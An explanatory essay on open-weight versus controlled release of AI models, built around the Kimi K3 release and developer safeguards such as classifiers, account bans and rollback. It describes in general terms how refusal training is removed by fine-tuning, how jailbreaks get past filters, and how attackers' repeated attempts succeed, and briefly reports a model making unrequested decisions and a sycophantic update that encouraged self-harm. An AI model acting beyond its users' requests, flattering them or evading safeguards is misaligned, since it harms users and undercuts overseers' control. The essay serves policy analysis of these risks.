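# Controlled deployment and the release of open-weight AI models

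## Weights, hosted access and the range of release options

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model outputs for a given input. Once training ends, the developer decides who else may have the file. A model is closed if the developer keeps the file and lets others send requests to computers under its control, and open-weight if anyone can download the file. Many plans for keeping capable models safe assume controlled deployment, in which one party decides who uses a model, sees what it does and can change or stop it. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up that control. People have argued over whether to publish weights since 2019, and the argument intensified again in July 2026, when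 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model not far behind the best American ones.

### What a person can do with the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If *x* is the text so far and *w* is the model's weights, the program computes *p*(next token | *x*, *w*), a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to *x* and starts again. Running a model, which is called inference, consists only of repeating these steps. It requires the weights, software to do the calculations and chips with enough memory to hold the weights. The calculations don't involve the developer, so a copy works just as well on a machine with no internet connection.

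Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights slightly, from *w* to *w* + Δ*w*, producing a new model that its maker can save and share. This costs little compared with the original training, which for leading models runs to hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research for some thirty governments. The report lists adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes as ordinary uses of fine-tuning.

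More training can also undo a developer's precautions. A model refuses to explain how to build a weapon because its developer trained it to, so the refusal is stored in *w* and can be trained away. Other safeguards, such as filters that scan requests or bans on abusive accounts, are separate systems on the developer's servers, so they are not included in the download.

The holder of the weights also doesn't have to write any software. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gave the command for running it on a free serving program, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) described another such program and a tool for training the model further.

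Whoever runs a given copy of a model is its operator. Only the developer and perhaps a few cloud companies under contract operate a closed model, while an open-weight model can have thousands of operators, most of them unknown to the developer.

### From internal use to full publication

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a spectrum of release options, from models for internal use only to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. The table below lists the main steps on this spectrum and adds what the developer can still see and change at each.

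| Release option | What the user can do | What the developer can see and change |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff use the model; outsiders have no access | All use that it chooses to log; it can stop the model at any time |
| Selected partners | Named organisations send requests, usually under contract | Each partner's requests and the outputs; it can end a partner's access |
| Public service | Anyone with an account sends requests through an app or from their own software | Requests, outputs and account details; it can filter, suspend, update or withdraw |
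| Service with fine-tuning | Users also submit training examples and use the altered model, which stays on the developer's servers | The training examples as well; it can test, reject or delete the altered model |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone runs, inspects, alters and copies the model privately | Download counts at best; it cannot see use or recall copies |
| Weights with data and code | Users can also study how the model came about and, with enough money, train it again | No more than with weights alone |

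Developers lose much more control in moving from hosted fine-tuning to downloadable weights than in moving between the more restricted options, which differ only in degree. A developer that moves from partners to a public service has far more users to watch, and its privacy promises may limit what it looks at, but it can still reverse the decision, which it cannot do after publishing the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take a model down, and that this stops many casual users, though a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can also roll out a fix to everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that operators switch.

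Some real arrangements fall between these rows. A partner that receives the weights on its own machines can do nearly everything that someone who downloads open weights can do, and only a contract and the partner's own security prevent the weights from becoming public. Many people also use open-weight models through a hosted service. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) counted seven providers already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, on the day its weights came out. Such a host is an operator and can monitor its customers much as a closed developer does. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can move to another or run a private copy.

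### Open-weight and open source

News reports often call any downloadable model "open source". In software, the fairly settled meaning of that phrase is that people get the source code and the right to use, study, change and share it. Weights are closer to a finished product than to source code, because nobody can tell from them what data the developer used or how the training went. Bengio and colleagues therefore reserve "open source" for models whose essential components, such as weights, code, training data and documentation, are public under terms that let people use them for any purpose. They note that experts still disagree about which components must be included. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object to calling most current releases "open source" because the term overstates how transparent they are.

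People use the term "open source" loosely. LMSYS, which worked with Moonshot on the launch of Kimi K3, calls it an open-source model, but Moonshot itself sticks to "open weight", as Willison points out. Moonshot's term fits the licence, which requires a business that sells access to hosted models, and whose group revenue passes 20 million dollars over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

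The missing data matter a good deal for science and audits. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that users of such models "might not know what's in there". The data matter much less for control, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. Licence terms do not restore control either. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence forbade it.

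### Misuse and loss of control

Open weights raise two kinds of concern, misuse and loss of control, and an argument that holds for one may fail for the other. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses a model to cause, as when a fraudster has it write phishing emails or an attacker has it look for a way into a company's network. Loss of control is harm from a model that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot readily stop. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario more strictly, as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

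In a case of misuse, the person running the model may be the one who wants to cause harm, so a safeguard that the operator can switch off offers little protection. This is the most direct argument for leaving control of the safeguards with the developer. When a model acts on its own against its operator's wishes, the operator is a likely victim and has good reason to leave the safeguards on, but may lack the competence to maintain them. A small firm that downloads a model may have nobody to read its logs, and it may damage the safeguards without noticing. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

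Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives a mild example of the second problem. It lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations, which means the model may make decisions its user did not ask for on a long task. It recommends stricter written instructions for anyone who needs the model to stay within bounds. This habit is far less serious than loss of control. Moonshot can correct it for all customers at once on its own service, but everywhere else each operator has to choose whether to address it.

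### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek R1

In February 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to hold back a language model for safety reasons. It announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, withholding the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in stages and released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 to the public only as a hosted service. Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper *Structured Access* turned this practice into a general proposal. It argued that developers should let people use a model without handing it over, preferably through the cloud, so that they can use its safe capabilities but cannot modify or copy the system to reach the dangerous ones. Most safety plans for closed models still take this approach.

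Meta instead moved towards open release in stages. In February 2023 it gave the weights of its Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the files on a public forum. That July it let anyone download Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model with 671 billion weights, under terms that allowed free copying and broad reuse (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues report that R1 matched o1, a leading OpenAI model of the time, on a number of benchmarks. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first such release since GPT-2, but kept its most capable systems closed.

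### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Within days, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it stopped taking new subscriptions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights makes commercial sense for a company in that position, because other firms can then serve the model from their data centres. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives further research and wider adoption as the reasons for the release.

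The model has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1. It has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which much of the network is divided into 896 separate blocks and only 16 of them are used for any one token. According to Moonshot AI's model card, each step therefore uses only 104 billion weights. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different blocks, so all the weights have to stay loaded. At about four bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but some parts are stored at higher precision, so the download is 1.56 terabytes.

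No home computer can hold that in fast memory. The vLLM team says the model needs at least eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips, and that it barely fits on a single B300 server. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, but for serving many users efficiently. Operators can rent the hardware. Hyperstack (2026), which rents out chips and so has an interest in showing that this is possible, ran Kimi K3 on 32 Nvidia H100s, an older chip, for 64 dollars an hour. That is about 1,500 dollars a day, which most hobbyists can't afford but nearly all organisations can, including criminal ones.

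Kimi K3 reopened the dispute mainly because it was so capable. By Moonshot's own account, it trailed only the strongest closed models at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a less flattering government test, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. CAISI (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The American models had their outer safeguards switched off for the comparison, but the public versions have them in place. No equivalent safeguards will ever cover every copy of Kimi K3. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model,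 CAISI had already noted that anyone who hosts such a model can get round its safeguards, however robust they are.

Commentators drew different lessons from results like these. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* called the model "kind of 'meh'" and judged that Chinese open-weight models could not yet do much damage. Commenting on an earlier British study of open-weight models and hacking, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that the distance between the "controllable frontier" and the "openly diffused frontier" was shrinking. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but others also put the lag between the two at no more than about a year.

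The debate in Washington was as much about China as about safety. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distillation (training its model on the outputs of American models), which Moonshot denied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table" (Thorbecke, *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*). GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the White House was also considering whether to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would cut off American access to their models without a licence, and that more than twenty technology companies wrote to oppose restrictions. A listing could keep Kimi K3 off the large American hosting services, but it could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded. According to Semafor's column, a ban would be impossible to enforce, and governments should prepare for powerful models that anyone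 can run without guardrails.

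## What safety plans assume about access and monitoring

Most of the measures that keep people from misusing a closed model run on its developer's servers while the model is in use. The developer scans requests, keeps logs, closes accounts and changes the model when something goes wrong. A plan that relies on these measures assumes the developer can carry them out. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, acknowledge in a joint risk framework that many safety protocols assume developer control.

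*The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, lists three features of closed models that help with safety: the company can monitor use, add guardrails and keep users from retraining the model. These features depend on who holds the weights and where the model runs. The table below lists all seven assumptions. In it, "classifiers" are smaller AI models that read requests or answers and block those that look dangerous.

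| The plan assumes that | Safeguards that depend on this | What release does to them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer holds the weights | Protection of the weights against theft, and through it everything below | Anyone can hold a copy, so there is nothing left to protect |
| Every use passes through a point the developer controls | Input and output classifiers, usage logs | Private copies run without them unless the operator installs its own |
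| The developer can recognise dangerous use at that point | Classifiers, later review of logs, investigation of suspicious accounts | The developer has no requests to examine |
| It can tell users apart and exclude them | Identity checks, account bans, staged access | A banned user keeps a working copy, and nobody needs permission to get one |
| Users cannot alter the model unseen | Training the model to refuse, checks on customers' fine-tuning data | Users can train the refusals away in private |
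| It can patch or withdraw the model | Rollback, updated classifiers, rewards for reporting flaws | A fix reaches only those operators who choose to install it |
| It is willing to do these things | All of the above | Each operator decides for itself |

Keeping a model closed makes the assumption in the top row true, or nearly true, but doesn't guarantee the others. Events at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on several of them.

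### Holding the weights and seeing every use

Someone who steals a model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model, so developers count the security of the weights among their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists it with classifiers and access controls in the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better, and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but outsiders can't judge from that count how hard the weights would be to steal, because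 it doesn't show how many issues remain.

Anthropic sells access to its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own platform. The plan therefore assumes that a few large companies under contract, and not only the developer, will keep to the same rules.

A developer that holds a model's weights can check every use, but it may not do so. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against help with biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, from the company's own disclosure, that those classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Contractors are presumably easier to trace than the general public, which limits the danger, but a large amount of traffic still bypassed a central safeguard for eleven months, even though Anthropic had the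 technical means to apply it. Downloaded models ordinarily run without the developer's classifiers.

### Recognising dangerous use and telling users apart

A request for help in finding software flaws may come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to repair them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company handles this by deliberately making its classifiers too strict. The classifiers allow clearly harmless requests and block plainly dangerous ones, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous requests and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. The margin is meant to limit the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick the safeguards. A minor jailbreak only gets the model to answer requests in the margin, and those answers do little harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous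 behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

The safety margin also affects honest users. When Claude Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The block covers most biology research. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version, and it maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. The 55% figure measures only how often the classifiers intervene, so confirming the robustness claim would require separate evidence of how well the filters hold up against determined attackers.

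Developers also review logs for patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. The report covers only cases that Anthropic caught, so it can't be used to estimate the share that Anthropic missed. The developer of an open-weight model could compile such a list only from customers of its own hosted service.

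Telling users apart matters because the same ability is useful to some people and dangerous in the hands of others. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable is for everyone, while Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, is for organisations that have applied and passed a check. Such vetting can work for a limited number of organisations but is much harder for the public. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both and required the company to cut off foreign nationals. User accounts did not include nationality, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify it in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Two weeks later the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned for everyone.

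### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how much protection comes from excluding people. Suppose each attempt to get dangerous help has a probability *p* = 0.5% of passing all the filters, independently of other attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
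|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops the attacker from trying again | 100 | 39% |
| The same, with filters that let through half as much | 100 | 22% |
| The developer excludes the attacker after 3 attempts | 3 | 1.5% |
| The attacker opens ten accounts and gets 3 attempts on each | 30 | 14% |
| The attacker opens 33 accounts | 99 | 39% |

Halving the filters' failure rate helps much less than exclusion does. To reduce the attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts to 1.5% with filters alone, the developer would have to cut the pass rate from 0.5% to 0.015%, a factor of about 33. On these numbers, identity checks and account bans provide much of the protection, but only while new accounts are hard to get. An attacker who can open 33 accounts has about the same chance of success as one who faces no limit.

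The calculation leaves out the effect of blocking harmless requests. If classifiers deliberately block many of them as a safety margin, a rule that closes an account after three blocks will shut out many security engineers and biologists. A developer can review accounts more closely before banning them, which gives attackers more attempts, or narrow the margin, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

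Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and the risk depends heavily on how they are related. At one extreme, 0.5% of attackers know a trick that always works and the rest have no chance. The risk then stays at 0.5% per attacker however many attempts each one makes, so excluding attackers after three attempts does not reduce it. If attackers learn from failure, their chance of success might be 0.5% on the first attempt, 1% on the second, 1.5% on the third and so on. Three attempts then give a 3% chance of at least one success, and thirty attempts spread over ten accounts give 91%, because the attacker applies the lessons from one account to the next. Identity checks are more valuable in this case because later attempts are more likely to succeed. If somebody finds a trick and publishes it, others can succeed on their first try, and bans are of little use until the developer fixes the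 weakness.

Published figures rarely show which of these patterns holds. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* gives sophisticated attackers' success rate over ten attempts as about half for prompt injection, a related kind of attack that uses specially designed inputs. That rate would result if each attempt independently had a 6.7% chance of success, or if half the attackers always succeeded and half never did, and the two cases call for different defences.

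None of this arithmetic applies to a downloaded model. Its operator can try as often as they like with nobody counting the attempts, or can switch off the filters, so the only remaining limit is what the model can do.

### Altering the model unseen

An open-weight model is released with its trained refusals, but users can remove them by retraining the model in private. Hosted fine-tuning carries a similar risk, even though the developer can inspect the training examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that researchers in several studies have tampered with models through such services, and that there is still no reliable way to detect harmful training data that a customer has disguised.

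When a model's weights are open, nobody inspects how it is used. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that versions with the refusals already removed are free to download from Hugging Face, so users do not need to know how to remove them. Refusal training teaches a model not to use certain knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place, where anyone who removes the refusals can use it. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on specialist material, such as virology protocols, which can make it better at a dangerous task than the version its developer tested.

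### Patching and withdrawal

The suspension of Fable 5 also shows what a developer can do about a weakness after launch. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier covered every user from the day the service returned, but it interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one.

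Withdrawing the model probably prevented little harm. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, though CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The episode shows that a closed model can be withdrawn within a day and come back changed. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost access for nearly three weeks.

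OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the closed model that was then standard in ChatGPT. Casper and colleagues report that outside evaluation found the new version excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Users did not have to install anything and could not keep the faulty version.

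Four months later OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. Casper and colleagues put its Hugging Face downloads at over three million a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in it, OpenAI could not have recalled those copies. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to find serious problems before release.

Rollback has limits for closed models too. The faulty GPT-4o reached the public before anyone caught the problem, and restoring the old version could not undo earlier conversations. Rollback works well against harm that builds up over many conversations, but it does much less against harm that a single answer can cause, such as usable instructions for a weapon, because the user already has the answer by the time the developer withdraws the model. Protection against that kind of harm has to come from classifiers and limits on who gets access.

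### Willingness

A developer with all these powers may still choose not to use them. Wide safety margins annoy paying customers, identity checks put some of them off, and a withdrawn model earns nothing. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Casper and colleagues write that "risk-conscious developers" can patch or withdraw a model, but developers less concerned about risk may not do so.

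Controlled deployment lets someone other than the developer decide that a model should be restricted. Anthropic regarded the bypass that Amazon found as minor, but Fable 5 went offline because a government ordered restrictions. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would let regulators block releases, internal use and even training where they judge the risk unacceptable. Such an order works on a closed model because one company, or a handful, can carry it out, whereas an order to restrict a published model would have to reach every operator.

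### What developers' safety claims rest on

With each major model, developers publish a "system card" that reports the model's test results and explains why they consider the release acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 makes it unusually easy to see how this judgment depends on control, because the two products have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them.

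The card uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that this model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The table shows how the card's main claims about risk would be affected if Anthropic published the weights.

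| Claim | What supports it | If the weights were public |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 can go to the public although the model has CB-1 capabilities | Biological safeguards that block dangerous requests | Fails, because anyone could run the model without them |
| Fable 5.1 can go to the public although its cyber capabilities are the strongest overall of any model Anthropic had released | Cyber classifiers with a wide margin, and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity | Fails, because nobody would need a jailbreak |
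| Only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos 5.1 | Verification programmes | Fails, because a copy of Fable's weights is a copy of Mythos |
| The model falls short of CB-2 | Tests of what it can do | Stands for the model as tested, but further training might raise its abilities, and Anthropic could not act on a mistake |
| The model remains well below Anthropic's own researchers at AI research | Tests of what it can do | Stands, with the same reservation |
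| The risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour is low | Tests of its behaviour, together with monitoring and other controls | Stands in part, since other operators might not monitor it |

A claim that a model can't do something still largely holds after the model's weights are published, but a claim that the wrong people can't make the model do it does not. A developer can rely on the first kind of claim while its models are weak. Once a model passes a threshold such as CB-1, the developer needs the second kind, so its case for release depends on keeping the weights private. Anthropic is open about this in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which describes Fable's safeguards against misuse and adds that this "allows us to make it available to all users".

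Anthropic's own tests give reason to doubt that a model's trained refusals would help fill the gap, even when nobody has tampered with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released three weeks after Fable 5.1, includes tests of the model as an agent doing coding and computer tasks without the extra safeguards used in normal service. In these tests, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. As a smaller example, the Fable 5.1 card reports that the safety instructions Anthropic adds to conversations in its own app improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An operator with a private copy could leave those instructions out.

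Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists seven measures against the use of its more capable models for chemical and biological weapons: real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders to report flaws), threat intelligence, rapid response and security of the weights. All seven would be less effective if the weights were released. For instance, outsiders could still report flaws, but Anthropic could not fix them in copies that others held. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August also relies partly on such measures in its claims about misaligned behaviour. Some of these claims concern the models themselves, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others hold that harm is likely to be mitigated, with help from monitoring, restricted computing environments and weight security.

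OpenAI relies on the same kinds of measures for its strongest closed models. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as developers whose tests could not rule out that a new model might help someone create a biological weapon. All three released their models after adding tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Making the weights public would remove these added protections without changing the test results, so OpenAI's argument that the risk is acceptable would fail, as Anthropic's would.

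OpenAI had to make a different argument for gpt-oss. Before release, it fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and tested what the altered version could do. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. This kind of assessment estimates how much harm a model could do with every safeguard removed, which is what matters once the developer can no longer control how the model is used. A model with CB-1 capabilities would have trouble passing it.

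### Measures that do not need the developer's control

Safeguards that work before release or outside the model lose little when the weights become public. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives its researchers' best guess at the two most important. The first is filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Early results suggest that this is harder to undo than refusal training, though a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. The second is a full-access audit, in which testers may alter the model as an attacker would. An audit gives the developer a better basis for deciding whether to publish the model, but doesn't make the model safer.

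Developers can also release classifiers and monitoring tools with the weights. A malicious operator will switch them off, but the Institute considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Other companies can also build them into products.

Staged access is still partly possible with open-weight models. A developer can offer a model as a hosted service, watch for unexpected uses, and publish the weights only if it is satisfied. What it learns remains useful after release, but once the weights are public, it can no longer act on new discoveries. The hosted phase may also be too short to reveal much about how people misuse the model. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 as a service for only eleven days before publishing the weights.

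Casper and colleagues review three technical ways to let people run part of a model themselves while the developer keeps some control, and regard them as possible steps toward a full release. In split deployment, some of the model's layers stay on the developer's server, so the user's copy is useless without a connection. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which few users have. The third approach gives users an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted for it. Existing systems can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

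The remaining defences lie outside the model. The update to the *International AI Safety Report* calls them societal resilience, meaning society's ability to resist, recover from or adapt to harm, and treats them as the last of several layers of protection. For example, Mozilla has used successive Claude models through 2026 to find and fix bugs in its Firefox browser. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Once a user installs the fixed version, an attacker can no longer exploit those bugs with any model, open or closed. Mozilla did part of this work with models that Anthropic had not released to the public, so even a defence that doesn't depend on controlling attackers' models can benefit from control over who gets a new model first.

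## The case for keeping capable models closed

Once a model can help someone make a weapon, its developer can defend releasing it only by pointing to filters, account checks and other measures that fail without control of the weights. People who want such models to stay closed build on this dependence. At its strongest, their argument has five premises:

1. Some AI models can give serious help to people who want to do large-scale harm, for instance with biological weapons or attacks on critical computer systems.
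2. The safeguards that keep this help from attackers are mainly developer-side controls, meaning measures that work only while the developer holds the weights.
3. Publishing the weights ends those controls for good.
4. Nothing else yet does the same work.
5. People can get most of the benefits of open weights in safer ways, and the benefits they would lose are smaller than the harm avoided.

Advocates of closed models argue that developers should keep the weights of capable models private until something can replace the controls of closed deployment, such as a safeguard that still works after release or a society better able to withstand attacks.

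Advocates often leave the fifth premise unstated, but without it the argument shows only that release carries a risk, as hosted access does. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues defend the premise at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) by looking for substitutes for open release. Outside testers can probe a hosted model and earn bounties for the flaws they find. Companies building on a model can write plugins, which the developer or an auditor reviews before publication. Trusted researchers can work through a special interface or receive the weights under contract. Seger and colleagues concede that these substitutes have gaps. Research into a network's inner workings needs nearly full access, and a company with more requests than it can handle may favour researchers who suit its interests. They therefore suggest that an independent body decide who gets access.

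Because release is permanent, waiting can be worthwhile even when the expected benefits of release exceed the expected harms. As an invented example, suppose that publishing a model brings 100 units of benefit and a 5% chance of 1,000 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 100 − 50 = 50. Suppose that waiting a year reduces the benefit by 20 but lets the developer learn for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer then publishes only in the 95% of cases where the model is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 80 = 76. If the developer learns nothing during the year and publishes anyway, the expected value is only 80 − 50 = 30. Waiting therefore helps only if somebody uses the time to test the model or prepare defences, and it helps less if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

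### Which models the argument covers

The argument applies only to models that can give attackers serious help. Seger and colleagues judged that open release of most AI had so far brought large net benefits, and recommended holding back only some highly capable models, "at least initially".

The paper uses "highly capable" rather than "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model that has fallen behind it can still be dangerous. On this view, Kimi K3 could be unsafe to publish even though it is some months behind the best closed models, while a model could lead every benchmark without being unsafe. Size is also an unreliable guide to danger. The paper cites a demonstration that ordinary drug-industry software, far narrower than a chatbot, could help design chemical weapons.

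The hard part is deciding where the dangerous level of capability begins. Seger and colleagues give examples, such as material help with biological weapons or successful attacks on critical infrastructure, but don't say how to measure that level. They recommend that developers assess what a model could do after someone has fine-tuned it for harm, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

### From the 2023 hearing to Anthropic's 2026 statement

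Dario Amodei made an early version of the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, the same month Meta made Llama 2 available for anyone to download. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described a six-month study that Anthropic carried out with biosecurity experts. The study found that models at the time could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. He warned that even if responsible companies added safeguards, bad actors could build their own model, steal one, or repurpose an open-source model once a powerful enough one existed.

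When questioned, he told the senators more directly that a developer in control of a model can moderate its use, alter it and revoke a user's access, but that after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He had little objection to the open models released up to then and thought there was room for small and medium-sized ones, but he worried about where larger releases were heading.

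The two academic witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, agreed with him. Bengio called himself a staunch advocate of open source and said the dangerous cases were a tiny minority, but he wanted careful evaluation before release. Russell raised the issue of liability, saying that a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets could not escape responsibility by printing a warning on the packet.

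Amodei's forecast has been fairly accurate, judging by Anthropic's measurements, which put Claude Fable 5.1 at the CB-1 level for chemical and biological weapons. However, the forecast and the measurements both came from Anthropic.

Three years after the hearing, the dispute over Kimi K3 forced Anthropic to restate its position. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had organised a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed it, and Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Anthropic published a first-person reply by Amodei.

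Amodei writes that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. His primary concern is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build stronger models than the United States and use them for lasting military superiority or for repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not these governments publish the weights, and that the worst model might be one trained in secret for an army. His secondary concern is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend.

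He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones only for the second danger. His reasons are that guardrails are very hard to apply to an open-weight model, its use is very hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. He writes that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

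Besides chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, Amodei asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. They would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons because China also wants to prevent them. He rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, for example, he expects attackers to gain more than defenders.

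The statement is more cautious than the five-premise argument. It repeats the second and third premises almost word for word, but leaves testing to determine whether a given open model poses a greater risk and whether anyone can reduce that risk. It also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio into training methods that might make open-weight models safer. In 2023, Amodei challenged advocates of open release to solve that problem themselves.

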